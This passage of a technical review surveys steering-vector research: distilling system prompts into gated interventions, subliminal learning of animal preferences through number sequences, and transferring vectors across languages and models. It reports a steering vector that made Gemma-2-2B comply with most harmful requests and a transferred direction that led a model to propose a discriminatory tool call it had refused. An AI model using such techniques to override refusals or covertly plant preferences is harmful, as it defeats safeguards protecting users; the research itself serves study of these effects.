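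Steering nearly matched prompting on personality traits, but steered replies were much less coherent and relevant. Averaged over all trials, they scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while the prompted models scored about 88 and 80. The order of the categories also changes within the study. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient, social types and style cues reached the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Public figures came last in both analyses, so that result is the most reliable, at least for untrained vectors at one layer of one model.

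### System prompts that state a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a single vector can represent a system prompt such as "You love cats", which needs no special format or biography. The question arose from subliminal learning, in which a model with a system prompt about loving owls writes sequences of numbers and a second copy of the model trains on them. The second copy then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the numbers have no apparent connection with owls.

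Blank and colleagues averaged the system prompt's effect on activations into one vector. They ran Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on requests for numbers, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral one, and took the mean difference in activations at the marker that opens the model's turn. They then added this vector in place of the system prompt while the teacher wrote numbers, and students trained on those numbers named cats significantly more often than the original model did. The vector could thus replace the prompt to a considerable extent. When they instead kept the prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, nearly all of the effect on the students disappeared. They found the same pattern when the teacher wrote code.

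The vector was not an exact substitute for the system prompt. On Qwen, the researchers added it at three times its measured size. They also tested how well Qwen predicts the teacher's numbers. Its average negative log-probability per token was 0.727 without the system prompt and about 0.586 with it. Adding the vector at half its measured size in every layer lowered the average to 0.682, about 32% of the prompt's improvement. The vector therefore missed most of the prompt's effect on the numbers, even though it carried the preference. The full paper describes subliminal learning as "primarily mediated" by a single steering vector, which fits these measurements better than the conference abstract's "mediated by a single steering vector".

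Steering with a vector failed to induce some preferences. Blank and colleagues computed a vector for each of 16 animals and measured how often steering made the model name that animal. They also trained a student on numbers from a teacher with the corresponding system prompt, and measured how often the student named the animal. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752 on Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering never produced the animal's name, and students didn't pick up the preference either. The peacock was an exception, because steering induced the preference but the student hadn't learned it after two passes through the training data. After ten passes, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did.

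A student might fail to acquire a preference because it can't learn the teacher's vector, or because the vector doesn't carry the preference. Blank and colleagues could distinguish these cases by replacing the system prompt with vectors they chose, including random ones. Students learned a direction similar to the teacher's in every case, even when the vector was random or had little effect on behaviour, like the ones for baby talk and Gen-Z slang. An inability to learn the vector therefore probably doesn't explain why the preference for raccoons didn't transfer. In these experiments, the researchers trained small low-rank changes to the weights. Subliminal learning didn't appear when they trained all the weights, so the correlation isn't evidence about that kind of training.

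The correlation across the 16 animals compares only steering and learning, so it also doesn't show directly which system prompts reduce to a vector. That would require measuring how often each prompt itself makes the model name the animal. If the raccoon prompt does so reliably and the raccoon vector never does, the prompt resists reduction, but if the prompt rarely does so either, there was little to distil.

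### What could predict resistance

Blank and colleagues attribute the failures to traits that the model represents weakly. Their evidence for weak representation is mostly that steering fails, which is what they need to explain. An independent measure would be more useful, and Bas and Novak tried one. They tested whether behaviours are easier to steer when the positive and negative examples used to build the vector are further apart. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, so separation did not predict how easily a behaviour could be steered. They describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so it is not entirely clear what they ruled out. Under either definition, the size of the differences between examples doesn't show whether those differences share a direction.

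Heyman and Vandeputte's explanation that some prompts need more than one direction is easier to test, without any training. One can record the prompt-induced shifts at a layer for many replies and stack them as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the shifts' total squared length. In the earlier example with four shifts along one line and a fifth at right angles to it, that share is 20/24, or 83%.

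A low share for JSON would support their explanation, while a high share would suggest that the gate or the training is the cause. The same calculation for the Marie Curie and raccoon prompts would show whether they fail for the same reason as JSON. The calculation wouldn't detect missing arguments unless each shift were labeled with the number or word in its instruction. Two requests for different numbers of sections, for example, can shift the activations along the same line and still need different replies.

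## Transfer to new inputs and new tasks

An instruction to flatter the user applies to any conversation, whether the next question is about tax law or is written in Korean. A distilled intervention is trained on a limited set of replies and may not work beyond them. Transfer can be to new questions of a familiar kind, to another language or task, or to a trait for which nobody has trained an intervention. Each kind needs its own test, because an intervention that works well on new questions can still fail in another language.

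### New questions about the same trait

Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test covers only new questions of the same kind as the training questions. One automated pipeline writes both the training and evaluation questions for each trait. If it tends to produce questions in which the user states an opinion and asks for agreement, like the one about commercial holidays, both sets will contain many of them. PSR's high scores show that it didn't just memorise particular replies, but it could still depend on this style of question. The model answers each evaluation question ten times, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't make the questions more varied.

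Trait scores are also averages, and a vector can raise an average while having no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why this happens more for some behaviours than others. Braun tested difference-in-means vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun didn't train an intervention to imitate a prompt, so the findings apply to PSR only by analogy.

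One predictor of reliable steering is how well the training examples agree on a direction. Each example gives a difference $d_n$ between an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and the steering vector $z$ is the average of these differences. One can measure their agreement as the average cosine similarity with $z$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{d_n\cdot z}{\lVert d_n\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

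For example, the differences $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ average to $(3,0)$, and their agreement is about 0.95. The differences $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ average to $(1,0)$, but their agreement is only 0.32 because the average resembles neither. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement.

Steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour were better separated along the steering direction. This seems to conflict with Bas and Novak, who found almost no correlation between separation and steerability. But Braun measures separation only along the steering direction, while Bas and Novak don't clearly define it. Bas and Novak also scored open-ended replies, and a predictor that works for two-choice answers may not work for those.

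Braun also computed vectors from seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and their success was correlated across the 36 datasets. Success therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the training prompts. Braun explains this by suggesting that some behaviours don't correspond well to a single direction. PSR also uses only one direction per layer, so a gate alone wouldn't solve this problem.

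For some behaviours, a vector trained on a single example transfers to new inputs. Researchers trained 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B, each on one harmful request, to make either a compliant answer more probable or the usual refusal less probable. The best vector made the model comply with 96.9% of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%, so the choice of example can matter a great deal. The training used only the probability of a chosen text, not prompted activations. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, because the model can already both refuse and comply, and the vector only has to switch between them.

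### How much training data an intervention needs

As part of SteerScope, Yang and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects a method's gain, which they define as its overall AxBench score minus the unsteered model's. The full training set for each concept had 144 labelled examples, half of which expressed the concept. They also trained the methods on 6, 12, 36 or 72 examples and calculated what percentage of the full gain each method kept.

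On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means achieved a fairly large share of its full gain with a few examples, while all-layer PSR needed more. But the full gain of difference in means on this model was only 0.35 in SteerScope's English test, less than a third of all-layer PSR's, so needing fewer examples doesn't make it the better choice for small datasets.

To test how much the choice of examples matters, Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept, with the same initialization. On Gemma-2-2B, all-layer PSR had an average gain of 0.63, with a standard deviation across the five sets of 0.12 for a typical concept. Single-layer PSR varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.08, but its average gain was only 0.13. The prompt didn't vary, because a language model had written it from the concept's description without using the examples.

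With so little data, all-layer PSR no longer beat the prompt. It gained 0.63 on the 2B model and 0.91 on the 9B model, while the prompt gained 0.79 and 1.06. With the full training set, PSR had beaten the prompt on both models in the English test. The two tests differ in how the model samples its replies, but the prompt's gain was similar in both, so the smaller training set probably caused PSR's weaker result. PSR might have done somewhat better with a new coefficient, since Yang and colleagues kept the one they had chosen with the full data. PSR was still the best activation steering method on both models.

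### From English to other languages

SteerScope's language test uses interventions trained on English examples. Yang and colleagues took 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept, with matching versions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used the same coefficient in every language. Because the unsteered model may itself score differently in different languages, they calculated the gain $\Delta O_\ell$ separately for each language $\ell$. Retention is the average gain in the four new languages divided by the gain in English:

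$$\text{retention}=\frac{\tfrac14\left(\Delta O_{\text{zh}}+\Delta O_{\text{ko}}+\Delta O_{\text{it}}+\Delta O_{\text{es}}\right)}{\Delta O_{\text{en}}}$$

In the table, each cell gives the gain in English, the average gain in the other languages, and the retention.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.84 / 0.85 / 100% | 1.03 / 0.98 / 95% |
| PSR, all layers | 0.95 / 0.87 / 92% | 1.18 / 1.13 / 96% |
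| PSR, one layer | 0.32 / 0.26 / 82% | 0.93 / 0.87 / 93% |
| LoRA | 0.80 / 0.74 / 92% | 0.69 / 0.65 / 94% |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.63 / 0.36 / 57% | 0.88 / 0.67 / 76% |
| Difference in means | 0.22 / 0.10 / 46% | 0.35 / 0.30 / 88% |

All-layer PSR transfers about as well as the prompt on the 9B model and slightly less well on the 2B model. Even in the new languages, its overall gain is at least as large as the prompt's. This would make sense if the model represents a concept along similar directions in different languages. The gates must also work in the new languages, either because the features they detect occur there too or because the gates are active at most tokens.

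Retention can be misleading when the original effect is small. A vector taken from a simple linear classifier had the highest retention on the 9B model, 123%, but it gained only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in other languages.

For most methods, the concept appeared about as clearly in the new languages as in English, but the replies lost more relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough English gain, and fluency fell more for 9. The vector trained with RePS raised the concept score by about 0.9 points both in English and in the new languages, but its relevance loss grew from 0.48 in English to 0.82 in the new languages, and its fluency loss grew from 0.17 to 0.43.

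All-layer PSR had a milder form of the same problem. Its relevance loss grew from 0.48 to 0.58 on the 2B model and from 0.20 to 0.27 on the 9B model, while its fluency loss shrank slightly on both. The prompt's relevance loss also grew, almost as much on the 2B model (from 0.11 to 0.20) and less on the 9B model (from 0.04 to 0.08), so part of PSR's increase may occur because an unrelated concept is hard to fit into a reply in another language.

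The test may also miss some failures. The judge isn't told to check whether the reply is in the language of the question, so a model that answered a Korean question in good English might lose no points. The replies also stop at 128 tokens, so the test can't detect an effect that fades or becomes too strong after that.

The test doesn't measure transfer to a new kind of task, because the instructions have the same content in every language. SteerScope includes mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but on these it measures only how much accuracy the model loses, not whether the concept still appears. Bao and colleagues measured both on school mathematics problems but didn't test PSR.

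### Traits that were not in the training data

PSR needs new training for every instruction. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another model. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed. It takes a steering instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a small feed-forward network turns the last token's activation into a steering vector. The steered model adds this vector to every token's activation at layer 20.

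The vector depends only on the instruction in the simplest version, but in the best version the hypernetwork also attends to the steered model's activations on the user's question, so the same instruction can produce different vectors for different questions. Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 concepts, with 72 questions for each, to make the desired responses probable. Like PSR trained on response likelihood, it imitates responses rather than the activations a prompt produces.

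Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, developed a successor called FLAS, short for flow-based activation steering. It moves each activation in several small steps, not with one addition. If $h_k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $c$ is the description of the concept, then

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(h_k,\tfrac{kT}{N},c\right)$$

where $v$ is a trained network, $N$ is the number of steps (usually three), and $T$ controls the strength. The network recalculates the direction at each step, so the path can bend. It also reads the activations of earlier tokens, which PSR's gate can't do. If $v$ always gave the same vector for a concept, FLAS would reduce to constant steering with coefficient $T$. Its training also rewards only the desired responses, with a penalty for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts.

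The table gives overall AxBench scores out of 2 on new questions, first for 500 concepts that were in the training data and then for 500 that weren't.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen / unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 / 0.762 | 1.075 / 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 / 0.373 | 0.751 / 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and question | 0.742 / 0.608 | 1.091 / 0.934 |
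| FLAS | 1.025 / 1.015 | 1.185 / 1.113 |

HyperSteer can produce useful vectors for unseen concepts, but it scores about 0.15 lower than the prompt on them for both models. Only its score on seen concepts supports its abstract's claim that it performs on par with prompting. Giving HyperSteer access to the question raises its score on unseen concepts by more than 0.2 points, which suggests that using one fixed vector per instruction is a serious limitation when the vector acts at a single layer.

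FLAS clearly outscores the prompt on the smaller model, even on unseen concepts, but by only 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues interpret the bent paths as evidence that effective steering is nonlinear. Restricting FLAS to one step, and therefore a straight path, lowered its score on unseen concepts from 1.015 to 0.837 on the 2B model. That is still higher than the prompt's score, so a bent path isn't necessary to beat the prompt there. Additional steps also give the network more computation, which could raise the score whether or not the path bends.

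Both systems need many training concepts. HyperSteer's score on unseen concepts rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training concepts doubles. FLAS overtakes the prompt on the 2B model somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. This probably explains why FLAS did much worse in SteerScope, where Yang and colleagues trained it on only 500. Its English gain on the 2B model was 0.62 there, below both the prompt and all-layer PSR. It kept only 43% of that gain in other languages, while HyperSteer kept 57% of its own. Training on more concepts might improve this transfer, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

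The unseen concepts are also similar to the training concepts. Both sets come from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma-2's activations, so the model probably already represents them in some form. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are limited in scope and that more complex ones would make a stronger test.

These systems also lack much of the simplicity that makes PSR interesting. FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2B model, and HyperSteer has more than 26 times as many.

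### Conversations, tools and combined traits

In each of Heyman and Vandeputte's three benchmarks, the model gives one reply to one request. The benchmarks don't test whether a trait lasts through a conversation, or whether the model can still use tools or reason through a long problem. SteerScope's mathematics test uses only problems from the lowest difficulty level.

A coefficient that works well for the first reply in a conversation could be too strong for later ones. By the third turn, the model's input contains two steered replies that already show the trait, and Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of earlier examples of a persona and of steering towards it add up. Steering could also put a flattering phrase in a tool-call field where a program expects a number, unless the gates stay off there.

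Combining traits is also harder than it looks from the formula. One can add the outputs of two PSR interventions at the same layer, but if both act at all layers, each gate would read activations that the other intervention had already changed. Heyman and Vandeputte combined PSR with a written instruction, but not with another PSR intervention. They mention that in 2025 Nguyen and colleagues used gates to steer several attributes at once, but those gates learned to act where activations conflicted with the desired attribute, not where a prompt would have changed them. For PSR, one could train two interventions together on replies to a prompt that asks for both traits, then check whether they work better than two trained separately.

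## Transfer to another model

The same prompt asking for flattery can be used in Llama and Qwen, because both accept English text, but a distilled intervention is defined in terms of one model's activations. To use it in another model, one can distil the prompt again there or try to transfer the trained vector and gate. Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the distillation in each of their seven models and do not report testing a transfer.

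They reused the method. For personality traits, they kept the questions and instructions, but each model generated its own training replies. All-layer PSR trained on response likelihood beat the prompt on Llama-3.2-3B but fell short of it on Qwen2.5-7B.

### When copying works

An activation has 3,072 entries in Llama-3.2-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so one can't add a vector from the first model to the second model's activations. Equal length wouldn't be enough, because training doesn't tie a particular entry to a particular meaning. One could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust its weight matrices to match. Apart from some details of normalization, the model would write the same text, but its old steering vectors would point in the wrong directions.

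The scale of activations also differs between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied three models whose activations had lengths of roughly 10 (Llama-3.1-8B), 40 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 40,000 (Gemma-3-12B) at the chosen layers. Adding a vector of length 5 would be a large change to the activations in Llama but a negligible one in Gemma.

Copying a vector from one model to another can work if one was fine-tuned from the other. Stolfo and colleagues computed format vectors from prompts, without training, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then added them to the base models without any map. Both base models followed the format instructions more often, whether or not the request also contained the instruction. On the 2B model, the copied vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model. This is likely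 because instruction tuning gives a model a clearer representation of instructions while changing its weights very little.

The fixed-projection method also uses the vector to set the intervention's strength at each token, so the copied vector had to be useful for reading the base model's activations as well as for changing them. A PSR gate may therefore plausibly transfer between such closely related models, though neither pair of models in this experiment had a trained gate to copy.

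### What a gate requires of a map

For models without a common origin, the usual remedy is to fit a map between their activations. One runs both models on the same ordinary text, records their activations, and uses regression to predict one set from the other. Write $s$ for an activation in the source model, where the intervention comes from, and $t$ for the matching activation in the target model. The two regressions give

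$$t\approx Fs+f,\qquad s\approx Rt+r$$

with a forward matrix $F$, a return matrix $R$, and offsets $f$ and $r$. In general, $R$ is not the inverse of $F$. No inverse exists when the activations have different lengths, and even when they have the same length, regressing in the other direction gives a different matrix.

A steering vector $z$ is a change in the source's activation. The corresponding change in the target is

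$$F(s+z)+f-(Fs+f)=Fz$$

so the offset cancels. The gate's vector $w$ doesn't change anything. It reads the source's activation, and in the target it has only $t$ to read. Substituting the return map gives

$$w\cdot s+b\approx w\cdot(Rt+r)+b=(R^\top w)\cdot t+(b+w\cdot r)$$

The reading vector therefore needs the transpose of the return map, and the threshold changes as well. The complete intervention in the target is

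$$t'=t+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((R^\top w)\cdot t+b+w\cdot r\big)\,Fz$$

Sadeghi and Becker derive the rules for the two vectors and credit them to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which trained the two maps together so that each would undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker drop the term $w\cdot r$ because they only rank texts by their scores, and a constant doesn't affect a ranking, but a gate requires the term because it determines where the gate opens.

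As a made-up example, suppose activations have two entries and a source activation $(x,y)$ corresponds exactly to $(2x+4,\;y/2)$ in the target. Let the steering vector $z$ and the reading vector $w$ both be $(1,1)$, and let the threshold $b$ be $-1$. The source's gate outputs 3 at a token with activation $(0,4)$ and 0 at one with activation $(1,0)$. In the target, these tokens have activations $(4,2)$ and $(6,0)$. The steering vector becomes $(2,0.5)$, the reading vector $(0.5,2)$ and the threshold $-3$, so the gate again outputs 3 and 0. Mapping the reading vector in the same way as the steering vector would instead give outputs of 6 and 9, and the intervention would steer most strongly at the token where the source does not steer at all.

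Real maps aren't exact, and their error affects both the gate and the vector. If the gate outputs 2.4 instead of 3 and the vector has 70% of its proper effect, the token gets 56% of the intended push. At other tokens, the gate might open when it should stay closed.

Regression also tends to shrink the variation in the gate's input. If the return map explains a quarter of the variance in the gate's feature, its predictions have only half the feature's standard deviation. Suppose the feature is normally distributed and the gate should open when it is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, which happens at about 7% of tokens. The predictions would exceed that level at only about 0.1% of tokens, so one would have to rescale the gate using data from the target model.

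The all-layer form adds further problems. The layers of a 28-layer model have no natural one-to-one match with those of a 32-layer model. The gates' inputs are activations that have already been steered, whereas the map was fitted on unsteered ones. If the map's error in vector length differs by a factor that varies across layers, one global coefficient can't correct every layer.

Even perfect maps between the two models' activations would reproduce only the prompt's effect on the source model. If the prompt affects the target model at different tokens or more strongly, an intervention distilled in the target could match that effect, but one transferred from the source could not.

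### How well reading and steering survive the move

Sadeghi and Becker tested both kinds of vector, but not together in one intervention. They moved vectors from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B to each of the other two, using one layer per model. They fitted the maps on activations at the last token of each of 12,800 texts, which were 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia articles and the first half of each sentence.

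Sadeghi and Becker computed all the vectors from true and false answers to questions and from positive and negative reviews, not from prompts. For steering, they used the difference between the two classes' mean activations. For reading, they adjusted this difference for how much activations vary within a class, because the unadjusted difference separated the classes less well.

Reading performance is the probability that a text with the property scores higher than one without it, minus the 50% expected by chance. Steering performance is how far the model's preference moves towards true answers or positive words, at a fixed amount of disturbance to its predictions on neutral text. The table shows each moved vector's performance as a percentage of that of the target model's own vector.

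| Source and target | Truthfulness, reading | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, reading | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Reading transferred better than steering in 11 of the 12 cases. The same was true for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question. After transfer, reading vectors kept 89–96% of their performance, while steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect on how often the model declined to answer instead of making an uncertain error.

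The choice of map mattered as much as the derivation implies. When Sadeghi and Becker moved reading vectors into Gemma, the vectors kept 86–91% of their performance with the return map, but between −10% and 17% with the forward map. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the wrong map had almost no effect.

If the two models' activations differed only by a rotation, the rules would be the same, and one matrix could move both vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such a rotation. For reading, it worked about as well in 10 of the 12 cases but clearly worse when transferring sentiment to Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76%. They didn't try it for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses rotations for steering, fitting them on vectors for one set of concepts and testing them on others. It also argues that language and vision models match approximately up to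 a rotation. Its vectors represent single concepts, not the effects of instructions.

The reading scores probably overstate how well a gate would work after transfer to another model. Ranking whole texts correctly is easier than giving the right strength at every token, and a wrong threshold or the flattening from regression doesn't change the ranking score. The ranking score also has a ceiling. On a scale without one, the reading vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79%, and still beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The 12 cases aren't independent, since they involve only three models.

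Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from real differences between the models. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Flattering replies would also differ from neutral text, so a map for PSR might work better if the data used to fit it included prompted replies.

A moved vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet had 72% and 70% of its effect. Different vectors can have similar effects within one model, so low similarity isn't evidence that a transfer failed.

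To find out how the two errors combine, one could distil the same prompt in two models, then test the target model with its own gate and the moved vector, with the moved gate and its own vector, and with both moved parts. Sadeghi and Becker came closest to this experiment when they steered only on questions that a reading vector had flagged, but that reading vector always came from the model they were steering.

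### From small models to larger ones

Moving an intervention to another model is most attractive when the source model is small and the target takes a lot of compute to run. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps steering vectors from small models to larger ones, computing each vector as the difference in mean activations between positive and negative prompts. Its formula adds the map's offset to the mapped vector, but the offset should cancel because a steering vector is a difference between activations. In the two-dimensional illustration, adding the offset would turn the correct vector $(2,0.5)$ into $(6,0.5)$, most of which has nothing to do with the behaviour. The practical effect of this error depends on the size of the offset.

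*Transferring Linear Features* moved vectors that control the reply language from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, where they also changed the reply language. These vectors came from paired texts in two languages, not from an instruction to answer in one. The paper also transferred features used for classification between models, and the resulting classifiers recovered almost all of their accuracy after retraining on the target model. For PSR, one could similarly keep the transferred direction and refit only the gate's scale and threshold.

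*VERS* (2026) makes the largest jump in size, moving a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to other Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. This direction comes from a system that explains activations in words and rebuilds them from the explanations. The direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, but its strength had to be tuned for each model.

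In *VERS*, reading transferred less well than steering, the reverse of Sadeghi and Becker's result. After mapping the larger models' activations into the small model, the system could rebuild only 33–39% of their variance, compared with 63% for the small model's own activations. But rebuilding a whole activation is much harder than recovering one number from it, which is all a gate has to do. Sadeghi and Becker's test is therefore the better guide for PSR.

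*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) transferred directions associated with harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by the neighbourhood they live in. The transfers were from 8 to 14 billion parameters in Ministral-3, from 9 to 27 billion in Qwen3.5 and from 8 to 70 billion in Llama-3.1. The directions were again not derived from a prompt, but from how often the source model made harmful calls. The maps between models were derived from harmless tool-use requests. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral refused to exclude applicants from poor neighbourhoods, but proposed a tool call that excluded them when the transferred direction was added.

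Bonás and colleagues still had to use the target model to choose the layer and the strength. The layers that best predicted harmful calls were at quite different relative depths in the source and target models: layer 21 of 34 and layer 20 of 40 for Ministral, and layer 26 of 32 and layer 78 of 80 for Llama. Matching layers by relative depth, which would be the obvious way to transfer an all-layer intervention, could therefore pair layers that do different things.

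### Moving the text instead of the vector

Blank and colleagues ran an experiment on "cross-model transfer" with vectors that did come from prompts, but no vector moved between models. They computed vectors for four animal preferences and six emotions in Qwen2.5-7B and again in OLMo-3-7B. Each model always received its own vector. Only the text changed: a model had to predict replies that either it or the other model had written under the corresponding prompt. The measure was the relative reduction in loss,

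$$\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}}-L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token. A positive value means that steering made the text easier to predict.

Steering reduced the loss most reliably on the model's own text. Steering OLMo with its own vector increased its loss on Qwen's number sequences and made no difference on Qwen's replies in ordinary language. Steering reduced the loss in every combination of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which belong to the same family.

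Blank and colleagues say this supports their explanation of why subliminal learning rarely works between different models, which is that a vector's effect on unrelated text is specific to the model. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show what would happen if one mapped Qwen's vector into OLMo. The mapped vector might still produce the right emotion without having a similar effect on number sequences.

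The experiment is more directly relevant to a third way to move an intervention, in which the steered source model writes replies and a new intervention is trained on them in the target model. This method needs no map and works with different tokenizers. It can work when the replies express the concept openly, as in AxBench, where an outside model wrote the training replies. It would probably fail to transfer any part of the prompt's effect that appears only in subtle choices specific to the source model.

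### Whether mapping is worth the cost

To fit a map, one runs the texts through both models and solves a regression, which Sadeghi and Becker did on an ordinary processor. This requires no judge, labels or backpropagation through the model. The same map can transfer any number of vectors between the two chosen layers.

This method is still roundabout for a single instruction. Moving a single-layer intervention of 6,145 numbers from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B takes a forward matrix of 12.6 million numbers, and the gate needs a return matrix of the same size. Distilling from scratch takes 1,000 judged replies per trait in the persona test, or 72 ready-made examples per concept on AxBench, plus the training itself.

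After mapping, someone still has to find a good coefficient for the target model. In Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test, each setting they tried meant generating and scoring another 200 replies. Mapping also requires access to the target's activations, and anyone who has that access and can run the prompt can usually distil it again.

The case for transfer is stronger when the target model would provide poor training examples or the source intervention took substantial resources to make. A base model may not follow the instruction well enough to produce good training replies, and a well-behaved model may rarely make the harmful calls that Bonás and colleagues needed as examples. In *VERS*, training the explanation system took substantial resources even for the smallest model. None of these problems arises with an instruction to flatter if the target model already follows it, so distilling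 again is safer unless there are many such instructions to transfer.
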